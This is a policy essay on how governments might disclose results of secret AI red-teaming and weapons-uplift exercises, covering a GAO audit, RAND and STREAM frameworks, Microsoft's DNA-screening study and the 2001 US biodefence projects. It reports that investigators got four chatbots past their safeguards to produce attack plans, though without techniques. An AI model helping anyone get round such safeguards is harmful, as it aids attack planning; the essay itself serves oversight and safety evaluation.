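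## What the public can be told

Most people have no security clearance, so they can judge a secret exercise only by what the government releases. Officials may be right that a model is dangerous or safe, but researchers and journalists cannot tell how good the evidence is without knowing something about how the exercise worked.

### Six degrees of openness

A government has roughly six choices, from least to most open.

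| What the government releases | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The fact that the exercise took place | Who is responsible for it and whether anyone is studying the problem |
| A headline result | Whether later policy fits the result |
| Methods without content | Whether the exercise was capable of supporting the result |
| A redacted report | Whether the evidence shown supports the conclusions |
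| Tiered access to the data | Whether the analysis holds up when approved outsiders repeat it |

Silence protects the most, but once people know that exercises take place, they can draw conclusions from it. Suppose half of all exercises have alarming results, and an agency publishes 80% of the reassuring results but only 10% of the alarming ones. If it says nothing after an exercise that people know about, there is an 82% chance that the result was alarming. The agency can avoid this by deciding how much to release before it knows the result.

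Anthropic and NNSA disclosed in 2024 that the agency was testing Claude, but not the results. Outsiders could see that nuclear specialists were examining the model and could ask who was in charge. They could also easily mistake the announcement for evidence that the model had passed.

A headline result is usually a sanitised finding, rewritten to inform a decision without including the hazardous detail. Livermore's two unclassified facts were sanitised findings. A headline is more useful if it includes the uncertainty. Suppose an exercise with 12 people on each side finds an uplift of half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so AI may have slightly hindered the experts or helped them a great deal. An agency that announced only that AI had helped would mislead people, and publishing the interval would reveal nothing about weapons.

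If the agency describes its methods, outsiders can do this calculation themselves. It can usually say how many people took part, how long they had, what the comparison group could use and how often the graders disagreed. The task description and the prompts are harder to release because they contain sensitive information as well as describing the method.

An agency could also prove that it had not changed its plans after seeing the results. Before the exercise, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the full protocol, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. The public would learn nothing from the code, but a cleared auditor could compare it with the protocol years later. The agency should add random text to the protocol before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents against the code.

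A redacted report contains actual evidence, but it can be hard to redact safely, as the inconsistent redactions of the Livermore reports show. Under tiered access, the agency releases more detail to people who have passed stricter checks, so more information leaves the agency but fewer people see it.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to decide how much to publish about dangerous material it had created itself, after its investigators obtained attack plans from four chatbots. The audit concerned terrorism in American cities, not a state program, and none of the plans involved a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. It is still the most informative recent case of a government body making this decision.

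Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agency consulted experts and chose two scenarios, one intended to cause mass casualties and the other to cause economic harm through an attack on the electrical grid. GAO picked the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each a scenario and a letter from A to D.

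The investigators ran the tests in spring 2026. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that they posed as ordinary users, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that they did not tell the developers. Every platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators still got what they wanted from each platform in less than 12 hours.

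GAO then checked the answers through research, site visits and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts could be tested safely. A bomb squad commander confirmed that a device in one of the plans would detonate. GAO also found mistakes. IBTimes UK reported that one platform chose a date that did not match any scheduled event, and that others drew inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO judged the plans largely viable but did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

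The agency finished its report on October 16 and released it on November 18. It withheld the prompts, the techniques that had overcome the safeguards, key details of the plans and the name of the platform behind each one. It replaced some material instead of just blacking it out, using a redacted re-creation of one platform's timeline, a modified version of an image and a simulation of a map. These can give readers an idea of what the investigators saw without showing them the originals.

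Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work, but that keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". The decision to publish seems right because the public already had access to the products, the companies had a chance to comment first, and GAO removed the most dangerous parts. The report also had some effect. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, said that one of the committee's first hearings would be about AI risks.

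### What the companies could not check

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, sent written comments that GAO printed with the report. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for any further detail GAO could share "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps improve its safeguards.

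GAO could meet this request without making anything public. It could tell Anthropic which accounts the investigators had used and when, and the company could look for the conversations in its own records. Anthropic would learn little about attacks beyond what its own systems had already produced. But some of the logs from the spring might have been gone by October, so an auditor who plans to report a problem to a developer should do so soon after the test.

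OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions to the plans from what the investigators had supplied, found elsewhere or worked out themselves. GAO replied by pointing to its description of its methods and saying that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience in assembling the plans.

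OpenAI's objection is a good one. A finished plan could look the same whether a chatbot supplied nine-tenths of it or only a tenth to an investigator who already knew the rest, but the first case is much more worrying. The full transcripts would show how much the chatbot supplied, but publishing them would be reckless. GAO could instead have someone label each element of a plan by its origin and publish only the totals. A weapons program red cell should do the same, since the exercise is supposed to measure the model's contribution.

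OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, ran the same requests through its newer GPT-6 Astra model, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It said that three of the original responses did not meet its policies and that the new model refused the prompts behind them. By that count, about 99% of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO still counted the platform among the four that had failed. Both assessments can be accurate, because an attacker doesn't need most of the answers to be harmful. This rerun is weaker evidence about the new model, because a real user who was refused would try something else, and GAO did not verify the results.

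Two of the platforms also removed parts of their chat histories after giving the answers. GAO could not determine whether they did this for safety or by mistake. Removing a dangerous answer late is better than leaving it up, but it does not help if the user has already copied it. Because answers may disappear, an investigator also has to save each one immediately, which creates another hazardous file to protect.

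### What readers could check

GAO tested each platform once. It agreed with Anthropic that these were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare platforms. A platform that fails an average of one test in 20 would still have had a 5% chance of failing its single test. The results show that each failure was possible at the time, but not how often it would happen.

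Readers lost less than they might think when GAO hid which platform was which, because customers could not have used the results to identify the safest chatbot. Naming the platforms could also have created an attention hazard.

The companies' anonymity may be weak. Four companies can be matched to four letters in 24 ways, but Scripps News indicates that the two platforms that removed information were both tested on the grid scenario. Anyone who found out which companies those were would have only four possible matches left. An agency that withholds names should therefore check whether its descriptions of how each company reacted reveal them.

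Readers can make some useful checks even on a heavily redacted report. GAO says on its summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic asked about the missing comparison with ordinary research, GAO answered that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the audit. The investigators measured the hours, but the "weeks or months" appear to be a judgement about how long the work would otherwise take, and GAO should have labelled it as one.

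Published results also let readers check what officials say in interviews. According to Cybernews, Walsh said the two mass-casualty plans were completely free of hallucinations, or invented facts. But according to GAO's published results, only those two platforms proposed an exact date, so the mistaken date presumably came from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions. If GAO had released only a headline, nobody outside the agency could have noticed the discrepancy.

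### RAND's open study of 2024

An organiser can avoid some of GAO's difficulties by designing an exercise for publication from the start. The research organisation RAND did this in an early study of AI and biological attacks, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study avoided classified information. Teams of about three people spent up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks, planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts then scored how viable the plans were.

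Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a model and those made without one. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models dated from 2023 and later ones have done much better in similar trials. The study also had only 12 teams. Splitting them evenly gives the smallest standard error, about 0.58 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

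Readers can make these criticisms because RAND published its method. They can see that the study had a comparison group, which GAO's audit lacked, and that the group was too small to rule out much. They could have seen neither if RAND had announced only that AI made no significant difference.

Avoiding classified sources makes a report easier to clear for release, but the plans an exercise produces can still be dangerous. Relying on public sources also limits what the study can show about states, because their scientists would start with more information than the internet provides.

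### RAND's way of deciding what to disclose

RAND later wrote a procedure for making such decisions. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, decide whether to publish hazardous information from its research. It draws on a review of earlier work and consultations with RAND experts in fields including biology, AI, information security and red teaming.

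Almost any true fact could help someone do harm, so the framework focuses on "information hazards of concern", which someone could misuse with little or no modification to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A good red cell plan would probably meet this definition, as would any weapon plan with the top score on Anthropic's feasibility scale.

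Researchers then rate how probable misuse is and how bad its effects would be, each on a five-point scale adapted from the American intelligence agencies. The two ratings correspond to one of 25 squares on a grid, and each square is classed as no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk work can go ahead without restriction. Riskier work may continue, but with limits on publishing details such as methods or data. In rare cases, the organisation may stop a project.

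The researchers answer the questions before, during and after a project. For a red cell, the answers could easily change, because organisers cannot know beforehand whether a team will come up with something new. The lead researcher and the organisation's managers each have defined responsibilities, and an independent body reviews their judgements. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends heavily on self-regulation, which can fail.

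The grid is quick to use and makes people explain their reasoning, but its five levels are rather coarse. If the lowest probability level covered everything up to 20%, a 1% risk and a 20% risk of the same harm would get the same score, although the expected harm of the second is 20 times greater. Organisers who are unsure about a serious case should also write down their actual estimates. They should score a new release together with everything they have already published, since several low-risk reports may together pose a high risk.

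### Reporting methods with STREAM

Another standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers what a report on chemical and biological evaluations should contain once a developer has decided to publish one with a model release. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is meant to help companies report results clearly and to help outsiders see whether a report contains enough detail to judge the test.

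A report that follows STREAM explains which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, and what they did to bring out the model's full ability. It gives the model's results, compares them with a baseline such as human experts, and explains how the company drew its conclusions. Most of this describes the test's method rather than its content, so a company can say, for example, that two experts wrote and checked each question without printing the questions.

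STREAM's headings work fairly well for government audits and red cells, though it was written for neither. GAO explained the threat, described its expert checks and acknowledged the main limits on interpretation. It had good reason to withhold how it had questioned the models. The missing baseline is harder to excuse, because a comparison group's score would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic's account of the nuclear classifier also left out a comparison with a simpler filter, which is hard to excuse for the same reason.

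Describing a weak test in detail does not make it a better test, and readers still have to trust that the company's numbers are accurate. STREAM makes weaknesses easier to find, which is perhaps why a company might prefer to be vague.

### The case against secrecy

Governments sometimes withhold results for reasons unrelated to security. Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) described an unpublished report on a red-teaming exercise that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped organise at a conference near Washington in October 2024. Over two days, participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems produce misinformation, leak personal data or otherwise misbehave. They also found gaps in NIST's own guidance on AI risks.

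NIST finished a report on the exercise but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Most of these sources were anonymous, so the motive is uncertain. The exercise was not about weapons programs and took place at a conference rather than in a secure facility, so it is hard to see a security reason for keeping the whole report private.

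The rules against misusing classification would not have helped here, because an agency that never publishes a report has not classified anything. Someone can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Livermore requests show that this can take a long time. A better safeguard would be to set a publication date and a minimum level of detail before the exercise begins.

The White House's 2026 framework for testing models' cyber abilities, under Executive Order 14409, is confidential for a more respectable reason, because a published threshold could help developers or attackers work around it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials applied the threshold consistently or relaxed it for a favoured company. CAISI's assessments might have given outsiders some independent evidence, but officials told the unit to stop publishing them.

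The government could disclose some test results without revealing the threshold. It could say each year how many models it had tested, how many had crossed the threshold, and how many developers had changed or delayed a release as a result. Monthly figures would be riskier, because so few companies release frontier models that readers could often guess whose model had crossed it.

Secrecy also makes errors last longer. Livermore's most important critics were inside the laboratory, and their critique stayed secret while officials repeated the headline result. A secret result may also be unpersuasive. If officials ask a company to delay a profitable model and will not say why, its investors and customers have only the officials' word that the delay is needed.

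### Publication cannot be undone

The strongest reply is that an agency cannot take back what it publishes, though it can still release a withheld detail later. If reviewers miss a dangerous detail, readers will have copied it before anyone can correct the mistake. A detail that looked harmless when the agency released it may also become dangerous because of later discoveries or better AI models.

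This is a good argument for delay, but a weaker one for permanent silence. Suppose that publishing a report would bring 10 units of benefit a year, and that the report has a 5% chance of containing a missed detail that would cause 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 25 units. If a second review would take a year and cut the chance to 1%, the expected harm would fall to 5 units. The agency should wait, because it would lose 10 units of benefit but prevent 20 units of expected harm. A third year-long review would lose another 10 units of benefit and prevent at most 5 units of expected harm, so the agency should publish after the second.

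Silence, like disclosure, can have irreversible effects. If an exercise finds that a model is dangerous and nobody outside the government hears about it, another developer might publish the weights of a similar model, which no one can take back. After such a finding, a short warning right away may be more useful than a full report two years later.

### Tiered access to Microsoft's DNA data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study led by Microsoft, offers a middle course between publishing data and withholding it. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check whether an order could produce something dangerous. In the study, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, without making them, and found that the software missed some of the new versions.

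The team told the software's makers about the flaw and worked with them on a fix before publishing anything, a practice borrowed from computer security. The work began in 2023, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then the updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

Other scientists needed the data and code to check these claims, but the same files could help someone evade the screening. The team gave the files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement, which can require them to keep the material secret. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so a person can receive a less sensitive part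 without the rest.

Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running. The plan provides for releasing material that is no longer sensitive and for passing the archive to another organisation if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted these terms, although it normally expects a paper's data to be openly available.

Tiered access lets approved researchers check the result properly by repeating the analysis and publishing any errors. Everyone else has to trust these researchers, and the gatekeepers could favour famous universities or friendly critics. Publishing the number of requests and refusals, along with the general reasons for refusal, would make favouritism easier to spot. Approved readers can also leak the material. If each had the same invented 0.1% chance of leaking as a red cell's readers, the chance of at least one leak among 50 readers would be almost 5%.

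A government that had not classified the results of a biological or chemical red cell could release them in three tiers. The public would get the method, the overall scores and the uncertainty. Vetted researchers could see the individual grades, with the names of agents and techniques removed, and recalculate the uplift. Only a few specialists would need the transcripts, and they could read them in a secure room without taking copies.

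Signing a secrecy agreement would not let a university researcher see most of the material from a nuclear exercise, because it gives no right to see Restricted Data. The Energy Department would have to clear the researcher first or prepare an unclassified set of scores. Those scores might be enough to recheck the statistics, but not to tell whether the graders had been right about the physics.

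## How other governments may read a secret exercise

A government can keep every plan and transcript from an exercise secure and still cause alarm abroad. If other governments learn that a state has had experts secretly planning a weapons program, they may mistake the exercise for a real program. They may also conclude that AI has made such a program worth trying.

In a hypothetical example, a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a secret weapons program. The rival assumes that 90% of states with such a program would have experts planning it with AI, and that 20% of innocent states would do the same as a defensive exercise. If the rival learns of such planning, its estimate should rise to about 19%. The estimate would also depend on whether the state had announced the planning as an exercise. If three-quarters of innocent states would do so but only a tenth of guilty ones would,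 an announcement would lower the estimate to about 3%, while a newspaper's exposure of a hidden exercise would raise it to about 46%. If guilty states made announcements as often as innocent ones, an announcement would leave the estimate at about 19%.

Other governments may also treat the exercise as a hint that such weapons are worth pursuing, much as Japan did when Western powers renounced biological weapons. An AI exercise could be a stronger hint, because the government running it can test models without safeguards and consult experts who know its secrets. Explaining the exercise may reduce suspicion but draw more attention to such weapons. A government can announce the purpose and rules, which probably do most to reassure others, and withhold the measured uplift, which probably does most to tempt them. Rivals may still guess that an unpublished result was alarming.

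### Bacchus, Clear Vision and Jefferson

The main precedent is a group of American biodefence projects that The New York Times exposed on September 4, 2001. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, reported that the secret research imitated the major steps a state or terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal. There were three projects:

- Clear Vision was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. It failed to obtain one, so it had a model built and tested to learn how well the weapon would work. The model lacked a fuse and other essential parts.
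- Bacchus belonged to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. Its staff assembled a mock germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same and whether intelligence agencies could detect such a plant.
- Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency program. It included a plan to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would still protect them. Russia had not supplied a sample despite repeated requests. Nobody in the United States had made the strain when the story appeared.

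Clear Vision and Bacchus used harmless substitutes for germs.

Very few people knew about all of this work. President Clinton took a strong interest in germ weapons but never received a briefing on the projects. The Pentagon did not report its factory to the White House, which learned of Clear Vision only after it was under way. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker wrote that the secret studies went beyond a 1975 White House policy on defensive research, and that nobody had told Congress of the change. Both accounts could be true, because the CIA could have briefed the committees on a project without telling them that it departed from policy.

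Few people had access to all three projects, so few could judge how they would look together. Some former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same things at the same time. A government that runs AI exercises in several agencies could make the same mistake, especially if few people know about each exercise.

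### The defence and the reaction

On the day of the story, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the work complied with the treaty, which allowed small quantities of an agent for defensive study, and had gone through legal reviews and congressional briefings. She justified the secrecy by saying it was better for hostile countries to know as little as possible. But when a reporter asked whether the disclosure had done harm, she said the details revealed had not harmed the program, according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). She also said the existence of Jefferson had never been classified. Her answers make a good case for keeping technical details secret but a poor one for hiding the other two projects altogether.

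The US and Russian governments were each more willing to trust their own motives than the other's. Reporters also asked Clarke whether Russia had complied with the treaty when it made the modified strain. She mentioned general concerns but did not answer. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001), Alexander Gorbovsky, an official in Russia's Munitions Agency, said the next day that developing a new strain would violate the ban. Russian scientists had already published an account of making the modified strain and called their work peaceful.

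American arms-control experts disagreed about the law. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated it, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". He said such experiments could be justified, but the government should do them openly.

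Foreign governments said little in public about the secret U.S. research. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, quoted a European official who expected Western governments to raise the matter privately. The official worried that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as biodefence. The muted response is only weak evidence that secret projects do little diplomatic damage, because the September 11 attacks came a week after the research was reported and drew attention away from it.

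The projects also became public just after the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. Administration officials told The New York Times that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke said it had "absolutely not" been a factor, though she also complained that the agreement would make biodefence very hard. Whichever account was right, other countries had reason to connect the rejection to the projects.

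### What the conventions forbid and permit

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The first part of Article I bans developing, producing, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies the type and quantity. The same germ can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons program. The convention does not define defensive research.

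The second part of the article bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Tucker reports that critics of Clear Vision read this ban as unconditional, so that a defensive motive could not excuse building the bomb. The CIA's lawyers thought the project's defensive intent made it legal. The critics have the better reading, because "hostile purposes" describes what the weapon is designed to do, and a copy of a Soviet bomb has the same design whoever builds it. It is less clear whether a model without a fuse counts as a weapon.

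The convention has no inspectors to settle such disputes. Instead, its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each report is due by April 15 and covers relevant activities in the previous calendar year. States submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, about 60% of the current number of parties. As of August 2025, states had made 65% of that year's reports available only to other governments. In a poll at a workshop for the officials who handle the reports, 59% of respondents said they hardly or never looked at other countries' reports, and only 7% said they did so regularly. These figures come from an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025), in which the head of the convention's support unit also says that the reports are not a substitute for verification.

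The United States left all three projects out of its reports, although it had held those reports up as a model for others. Tucker says the Bush administration seemed to imply that the reporting system covered only the Defense Department, not the CIA. That might excuse leaving out Clear Vision, which was a CIA project, but not Bacchus, which the Defense Department ran.

In August 2026, a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) provisionally agreed on its text on confidence-building measures and most of a list of verification topics to discuss later, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its last session is due to run from December 7 to 11. The group needs consensus on the whole report, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

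The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about reporting. OPCW's *Article X*, from the organisation that enforces the convention, requires every party to provide information each year on its programs for protection against chemical weapons. An exercise in a defence ministry's protection program could well fall under this duty. The convention also allows inspections and, like its biological counterpart, permits protective work. Its definition of a chemical weapon depends on the owner's intent and on whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit a permitted purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention, explains that the second test guards against abuse of the first, since a state could otherwise stockpile chemicals and claim good intentions.

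### Tucker's case against threat assessment

Tucker was writing about laboratory studies that make new or modified germs to plan defences against them. The Bush administration was expanding this work, along with "Red Teaming", and argued it would shorten the delay between discovering a threat and having a vaccine or drug.

Tucker argues that such studies can make a country less safe. Other governments cannot easily see the researchers' intentions, so they respond to what the researchers can do. They start similar programs as a precaution, and these may gradually become offensive. Tucker calls this a "biological security dilemma", in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel threatened. Secrecy makes the suspicion worse, and the studies also create dangerous material that an insider could steal.

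Tucker also doubts that the studies predict much, because analysts tend to assume an adversary would solve a problem the way they would. This mistake, called mirror-imaging, is a serious problem for a red cell too. American experts who plan a weapon with an American model may find a route that a foreign program would never choose. The exercise would then prepare the government for the wrong threat and leave behind a plan that nobody else had thought of.

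Defenders of threat assessment can point to how wrong untested assumptions have been. Miller and colleagues recount that American intelligence suspected the Soviet and Iraqi germ programs but did not fully understand them until officials defected in the 1990s. By then the United States had little recent knowledge of weapons it had given up decades earlier. If officials had wrongly assumed that the anthrax vaccine worked against the modified strain, soldiers would have gone to war without the protection they thought they had.

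The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Gerald Parker, who directed a threat-analysis office at the Department of Homeland Security, said the department would not deliberately make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might test its defences if it had validated information that someone else had done so. Tucker would also allow tests against germs that other countries had already developed, but only rarely and with the president's authorisation. The Jefferson plan was fairly defensible by that standard, and would have been easier to defend if the United States had announced it.

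The evidence for an arms race is thin. Tucker describes how one could start but names no country that began a weapons program because of American biodefence. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that threat assessment makes attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately spreading disease. That is plausible but would be very hard to measure. It is also difficult to show that a threat assessment prevented an attack, so neither side can settle the argument by counting cases.

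### When nothing is built

An exercise done with text and a model avoids the clearest legal problem of 2001. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lists germs, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and a written plan is none of these, so it would be hard to argue that writing and grading a plan with no intention of using it breaches the convention. The exercise also produces no vial that could be stolen and no mock factory that a satellite could photograph.

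A text-only exercise still carries legal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that studies of whether AI helps people make weapons could inadvertently breach either convention or national security law, which is one reason researchers use benign proxy tasks. Both conventions ban the development of weapons, and development normally starts with a design. The treaty text in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also forbids "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons. A lawyer could argue that a detailed plan written for a defence ministry counts as preparation. That argument seems weak if the exercise ends with a score, but stronger if officials pass the plan to a military laboratory. An exercise that gave an AI agent control of laboratory equipment would no longer be text-only.

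It is also harder to prove that a text-only exercise is innocent. Inspectors can check whether a quantity of chemicals fits its stated purpose, but a written plan gives them no amount to check. A suspicious government would have to judge the exercise almost entirely by its intent, and the first months of a real program might also consist of specialists, a model and a folder of documents. Destroying the folder would not help much, since outsiders could not be sure that no other copies existed.

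An exercise's design can provide some evidence of intent. A real weapons program would have little reason to make half its experts work without AI, or to pay graders to score faulty plans without correcting them. Organisers who include a comparison group and tell graders not to improve the plans can therefore show more easily that their purpose was measurement. An exercise in which everyone has the best model and the graders fix every mistake looks much more like weapons development, whatever its organisers intended.

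Neither convention covers nuclear weapons. Other governments already know that the United States has a nuclear arsenal, so a nuclear exercise there would reveal little about its intentions. The same exercise in a country that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons could cause a crisis.

### Notification, joint exercises and legal review

The existence of an exercise is probably the hardest part of it to keep secret, because everyone involved knows about it and can reveal it in a sentence. A government should therefore decide what it would say if the exercise became public, and consider saying it before that happens.

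Tucker recommends listing every biodefence project in the yearly reports, including classified ones, without the sensitive technical details. For a red cell, an entry could give the responsible agency, the purpose, the dates and a statement that nobody made or tested anything. Such an entry would reveal less than press reports from 2001, which Clarke said had done no harm. Few officials read the yearly reports, so it might not reassure many people at first. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence building measures* that many states do not take part and that observers doubt whether the reports are complete. But if the exercise leaked later, the government could point to an entry it had written before anyone accused it.

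Telling allies privately about an exercise is easier, and would have spared European governments an unpleasant surprise in 2001. But it does less to reduce the danger of an arms race, because allies are usually the least likely to suspect a real program. A government could send the same brief notice to its rivals. They might dismiss it as a cover story or ask questions the government did not want to answer, but they would be less likely to first learn of the exercise from a newspaper.

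A joint exercise gives other countries better evidence because their own specialists can watch what happens. Tucker suggests a formal system of shared research with Canada and the European Union. Foreign participants might also reduce mirror-imaging by approaching the task differently. But every extra person could leak information, and nuclear work would require an agreement allowing the partners to share Restricted Data.

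A rival might see an exercise run by several NATO members as an alliance weapons program. An observer from a neutral country would be more persuasive than one from another member, and could check the rules, the comparison group and the disposal of the records without reading the plans. Tucker named Sweden as a possible partner outside NATO, but Sweden joined the alliance in 2024, so organisers might now look to Switzerland. Russia would be the most convincing partner but also the least realistic, since even in 2004 its defence ministry kept Western scientists out of its biodefence sites.

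Legal review is most useful before the exercise starts and when the reviewers work outside the agency running it. Lawyers had approved the projects exposed in 2001, but Pentagon lawyers reviewed the Pentagon's own plan for the anthrax strain. The White House arranged a joint review of Clear Vision by several departments only after the work had begun, and officials reopened the argument when it ended. Tucker proposes a board drawn from several departments, including State, with the power to review even unacknowledged programs. Congress's intelligence committees would also receive detailed reports. Tucker admits that such a board could fail if its members colluded or senior officials acted in bad faith, and cites the Justice Department memo that argued the president could disregard bans on torture.

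Even an honest review may not persuade other countries. Leonard observed that once a secret program comes to light, people tend to ignore lawyers' fine distinctions and choose the harshest interpretation. A classified legal opinion is especially unconvincing because foreigners cannot read it. The government could publish the reviewers' conclusion and the limits they set, such as a ban on laboratory work and on sharing plans with military laboratories. Other countries could not verify that the organisers had obeyed those limits, but participants would know the limits and could report a breach.
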